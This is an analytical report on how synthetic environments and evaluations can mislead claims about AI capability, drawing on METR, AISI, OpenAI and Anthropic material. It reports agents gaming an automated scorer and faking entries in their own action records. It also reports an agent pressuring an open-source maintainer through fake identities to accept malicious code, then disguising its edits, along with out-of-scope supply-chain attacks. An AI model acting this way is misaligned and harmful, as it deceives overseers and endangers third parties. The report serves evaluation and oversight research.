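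The agents were wrong about the test itself. The benchmark's developers estimate that about 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, and many of the agents that turned to cheating had received such a task by accident. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out the answers the automated scorer expected. They didn't just submit them, because they believed the scorer would also check the record of each attempt and reject answers obtained by a forbidden method. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, so the answers would have passed.

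Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. METR later concluded that their main aim was to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal an answer key. An AI system classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. It found interest in the scorer in 97 and in solutions or other agents' records in 89. It classified the main motive as understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60, and as finding solutions or records for about 30. The two motives overlap, since another agent's record might also reveal how the scorer had assessed that agent.

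Recognising the test therefore made the agents try harder to satisfy the grader. At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, which all appeared to be small trials. In their reasoning about this, the agents wrote about the automated scorer and seldom about deceiving people.

METR had unusually good access, including about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. But the transcripts were so long that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them, although Sol had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that Sol had lied. METR had no time to check the classification of motives carefully, and its search for agents that knew they were doing something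 unintended covered only 10 to 30 transcripts. The transcripts also came from agents that had used the message board, so they are not evidence of how common such conduct was among all the agents OpenAI launched.

### Live and simulated tests at the UK's AI Security Institute

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its test agents internet access. It wanted them to be able to download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs, in which seven models attempted to break into simulated networks. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests. In ten of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet:

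| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

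The table overstates how much independent evidence there is. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts an earlier one had left behind. The nine runs with Mythos 5 are therefore not nine independent tests of its tendencies.

OpenAI notes that the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't explain how the agents could use the open internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within its scope. AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed for the intended solution.

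The agents' beliefs are less clear here than in the other incidents. AISI describes its evidence so far as mixed and says it can't yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. For example, when someone publicly challenged the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. This deception would make sense whether the agent thought it was facing a real maintainer or a character in a simulation, so it doesn't show which the agent believed.

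AISI later tested GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, where no outside party could be harmed. TNW's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version, again without cyber classifiers, often carried out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that others will install. Nobody had asked for this, and the targets were out of scope. OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite impression of the two models. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI said at Astra's launch that Sol had often gone beyond its authorised target and that Astra never had:

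| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| AISI: completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Both results could be accurate. AISI's figure counts completed attacks, so it depends on skill as well as willingness. If Sol attempted an attack in 50% of runs and succeeded in one attempt out of eight, it would complete one in about 6.3% of runs. If Astra attempted one in 35% of runs but succeeded in five attempts out of six, it would complete one in about 29.2%. Astra would then be more dangerous despite being less willing to attack. Attempt rates would show whether this happened.

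Astra may also have behaved differently in the two tests because it recognised OpenAI's as a check on its conduct and AISI's as a hacking game, or because OpenAI's test was closer to situations in its training. OpenAI warns that observing no failures in its tests doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in other settings.

AISI's live and simulated results are not a paired test of real and artificial settings. Astra was not among the models with reported actions in the live runs. Sol took unauthorised action in one of 35 live runs and completed an attack in 6.3% of simulated runs, but the tasks differed, and so did the types of conduct counted.

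### Did synthetic training cause the incidents?

None of these investigations tested whether training in synthetic environments produced the behaviour. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigations to examine whether such misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement-learning runs.

Some facts make it plausible that training contributed. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, two months before the attack, although this doesn't mean they were rewarded for it. One researcher told METR that the agents had also learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. The agents treated a scorer reading their actions as a problem, but not a scorer reading their reasoning. METR suggests, as one possibility among several, that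 reinforcement learning may have taught them this, since OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought.

The test conditions could have produced the incidents even if the models had trained mostly on real systems. Anthropic gave its models false information about their setting. Many of OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks, and AISI's had internet access without clear rules for using it. All three organisations ran the models without some of their usual safeguards.

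Separating these explanations would take a controlled experiment. A developer could train two copies of a model for the same length of time, one in environments where every system the model could reach was a permitted target, and the other in environments that also contained clearly marked outside systems, with a penalty for interacting with them. The developer would then put both copies in a sealed network with increasingly strong signs that a target was real, and record when each one stopped. Either copy might stop because it had recognised the test, so the developer would also need to measure whether it had, for instance with a probe.

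## Capability claims by developers and who checks them

Much of the evidence developers use to decide whether to release a model comes from synthetic environments. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, defines levels of dangerous capability and ties safeguards to each level. The company runs automated tests, asks experts to interpret the results, and judges which level the model has reached. That judgement affects who may use the model, which requests it refuses, and how tightly the company isolates it during training.

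### Two errors and their costs

A developer can credit a model with an ability that it lacks outside the simulation when graders are lenient or simulated customers are undemanding. A developer can also miss an ability that the model has when tests reject correct work, the computing budget is small, or the harness is poor.

If a developer overrates a model, a customer may put it in charge of refunds and learn of its failures from complaints, and investors who trust the score may pay for revenue that never arrives. If the developer underrates it, the customer keeps paying for work the model could do, and investors who trust the score may hold on to a company whose product the model is about to replace.

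For a safety threshold, overrating a model brings delays and restrictions that nobody needed. Underrating it puts a dangerous ability on sale without the right safeguards. If p is the probability that the model has the ability, treating it as dangerous has the lower expected cost when

p × cost of missing the ability > (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm

If missing a dangerous model would do 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should apply the safeguards once the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. A simulation can therefore justify safeguards even if it is too crude to prove that the model is dangerous.

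For forecasts, as for gains from training, a growing gap between measured and real capability is a bigger problem than a large but constant one. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If such a measure always overstates the real task length by a factor of two, every forecast date is 4.7 months too early, but the trend is right. If the real length doubles only every eight months, the measured length grows 34-fold in two years while the real length grows eightfold.

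### An attack on a simulated company

AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones" to test whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview, tested in April 2026, was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

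In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished six of ten attempts. If the two versions were equally capable, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 37% of the time, so these counts alone are weak evidence of improvement. The newer version also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. The earlier version had never finished that range because it got stuck on the office systems before reaching the industrial ones.

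AISI says that the ranges, unlike real networks, have no active defenders and little defensive software, and don't penalize a model for actions that would set off an alarm. The model also starts with access to the network. AISI concludes that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems once it is inside, but says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

Even a modest defence could greatly reduce a model's success rate over a 32-step attack. If a defender had a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the attacker at each step, a model that finishes 60% of undefended attempts would finish about 12%. This is only an illustration, because a model that expected a defender might move more quietly, and these ranges do not reward it for doing so.

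The same test can also understate what the model can do. AISI limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker with more money could go further. On its shorter cyber tasks, AISI caps tokens at 2.5 million and uses a simple harness so that it can compare models over time. It acknowledges that this understates the models' abilities. Without the cap, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate the length of task at which they start to fail.

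Comparisons between models may still be accurate despite some of these faults. AISI has used the short tasks and the ranges to place an open-weight model, which anyone can download, four to seven months behind the frontier. If the lack of defenders raises both models' scores equally, that lag is about right even though both scores are too high. AISI plans to add active defences to future ranges, which would test whether the effect is equal.

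### From "cannot rule out" to "Critical"

A model reaches OpenAI's highest cyber level, "Critical", if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that, based on preliminary tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached this level. It hadn't established that Astra met either condition, but it paused internal work on the model that lacked stricter security controls, and promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test it. This is roughly what follows from the cost inequality when a miss would be very harmful.

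OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence behind the formal designation on 1 September. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, all disclosed between June and August. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. While attempting these tasks, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

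Experts then had Astra work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

Newly discovered flaws in real software are much better evidence than a finished exercise in an undefended network. Astra couldn't have memorized them, and their value as evidence doesn't depend on a simulated company behaving like a real one. But the condition refers to "many" critical systems and no human intervention, whereas OpenAI describes expert-led work on one browser and one operating system, along with the V8 tests. The post omits how many attempts Astra needed and how much direction the experts gave. Readers can be fairly confident that Astra can attack some hardened software,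 but less confident about whether it meets OpenAI's condition.

The case for releasing Astra relied more on simulations. In one set of tests, OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and left nearby security systems as bait. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to break into them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In tests that used tricks to obtain forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. A model's ability to recognise tests could have affected either result, and people who want to misuse Astra will invent tricks that the tests don't contain.

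OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to defenders. It warned other users that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks not obviously related to security. In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. Users will face these delays and interruptions even if the designation is correct.

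### Three measures of research at Anthropic

Anthropic has published three figures for how much its models speed up the work of building their successors. The figures seem to describe very different amounts of progress.

The largest claim comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

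The figure of 52 measures how much faster the finished program runs than the starting one, not how much faster Claude does research. A slow starting program makes the figure larger, and a company's main training code is unlikely to have as much waste left in it because engineers have already tuned it for years. The task has a fixed goal and automatic checks, so the result shows skill at the kind of work best suited to reinforcement learning.

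Anthropic describes a less clear-cut example in the same article, in which its agents worked on training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. A score of 0% meant the result with the weak supervisor alone, and 100% meant the result of training on correct answers. Two researchers reached 23% in about a week, and the agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours. But the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

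The second figure is an index of how much research and development Claude "leads", and it stood at 26% in August 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from Epoch AI running from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. Work counts as led by Claude at AL4, where the model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt and a person supervises. Anthropic had its own models rate the work using internal records, such as Slack messages.

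The index was below 1% in February, and a few misread records couldn't explain such a large rise. Lenient rating could explain it if much of the work was close to the boundary between AL3, where Claude collaborates under close direction, and AL4. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. If people rated a random sample of records from both months without seeing Claude's verdicts, their ratings would show whether Claude had applied the boundary differently.

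Anthropic's public position in August was that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). This third figure refers to the speed of the whole process.

All three can be true because a large speed-up in part of the work produces a much smaller speed-up overall. Suppose 26% of the original research time went on work that Claude now leads, 64% on work that it now shares, and 10% on everything else. If the first part becomes ten times faster and the second one and a half times faster, the whole job takes 55% as long, an overall speed-up of about 1.8 times. Making the first part 52 times faster instead would raise the overall speed-up only to about 1.9 times.

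Human attention seems to be one limit on the total. According to an Anthropic study covered in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, AI agents at the company spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. Experiments also take computing time, however quickly someone can write them.

### METR's November assessment

Of the three claims, the one about the whole process has held up least well. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

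The estimate relies heavily on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

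The index can't show whether the improvement carries over to real work. METR itself cautions that the index measures easily checked tasks and may overstate real improvement, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that AECI contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's own index. Laboratories have been buying environments for those tasks. If the environments have come to resemble the benchmarks more closely since October 2025, part of the acceleration could be a better fit to the tests. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this without knowing what the models trained on.

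Staff estimates are higher still. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive with AI as without it. The polls were informal, and programmers in METR's first trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI caused about 80% of it.

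The August statement may have been correct when Anthropic made it. According to Brinsa, a private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one leading indicator in that report. Given this uncertainty, "not yet by a factor of 2" and "about twice as fast" are compatible with the same data, but they give readers opposite impressions.

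The choice of words matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the new evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed it. Because OpenAI was unsure whether Astra had reached the higher level, it acted as though the model had. Anthropic, by contrast, publicly described an estimate close to the threshold as below it in August.

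### Who can check

METR had better access than outsiders usually get. Its team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, reviewed internal benchmark scores, computing data and staff numbers, saw results for unreleased models, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

Anthropic also had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would help others go faster, and he promised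 a report with Anthropic's own analysis. His argument is reasonable for training methods but less persuasive for facts about measurement, such as how often a grader is wrong.

An evaluator with access to non-public material can find errors that a reader of the published claim would miss. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument using some non-public material and found that Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

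Such reviews have mostly depended on the developer's permission. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says public evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic's evaluators are to have access comparable to its employees'. McCandlish says METR's assessment began earlier and is separate. The pledges also need to cover publication because, as METR's assessment shows, an evaluator can see nearly everything and still be unable to show readers the evidence.

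The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission investigate general-purpose models without an invitation from their developers. The Commission can demand documents from developers, and if these are insufficient or it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The required documents cover the training process and evaluation results, so the Commission could reasonably ask which kinds of environment a model was trained in.

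Illinois has taken a different approach, with a law on audits. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised and reported the results accurately, which would catch the miscounted survey answer. But an accurately reported score can still be misleading, so an audit would reveal a sim-to-real gap only if the auditor also examined the graders or ran the model on real work.

OpenAI has proposed safety cases for training. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. One written before a training run can't include tests of the finished model, so it has to rely on extrapolation from earlier models and simulations. Reviewers would therefore need to see how accurate such extrapolations have been.

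### What would make a claim checkable

METR has already asked a developer about the conditions behind a score. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements of GPT-5 were not misleading. A published list for claims that rest on synthetic environments would need five items. A developer could give the sensitive details to an outside evaluator and publish only totals.

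- The types of training environment, with the approximate share of training in each and any that share a format, supplier or grader with the test. This would let a reader distinguish practice on similar tasks from transfer.
- Results on real tasks held out of training, from before and after the training in question, and judged by someone other than the training grader. For a coding claim, these could be new problems whose solutions the projects' maintainers review. A cyber claim would need defended networks or current software, tested with the owners' permission.
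- The grader's error rates in both directions, measured on the trained model's own attempts. The rates on an earlier model's attempts can miss a trick that training has since made common.
- The harness, including its tools, memory, token budget and active safeguards, with both models run in the same one. OpenAI's published cyber results for Astra, for instance, used the special access planned for defenders, not the version most customers get.
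- The number of attempts per task and the number of tasks, along with how the developer chose which attempts to report. AISI's "three of ten" tells a reader that the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. A bare "30%" would not.
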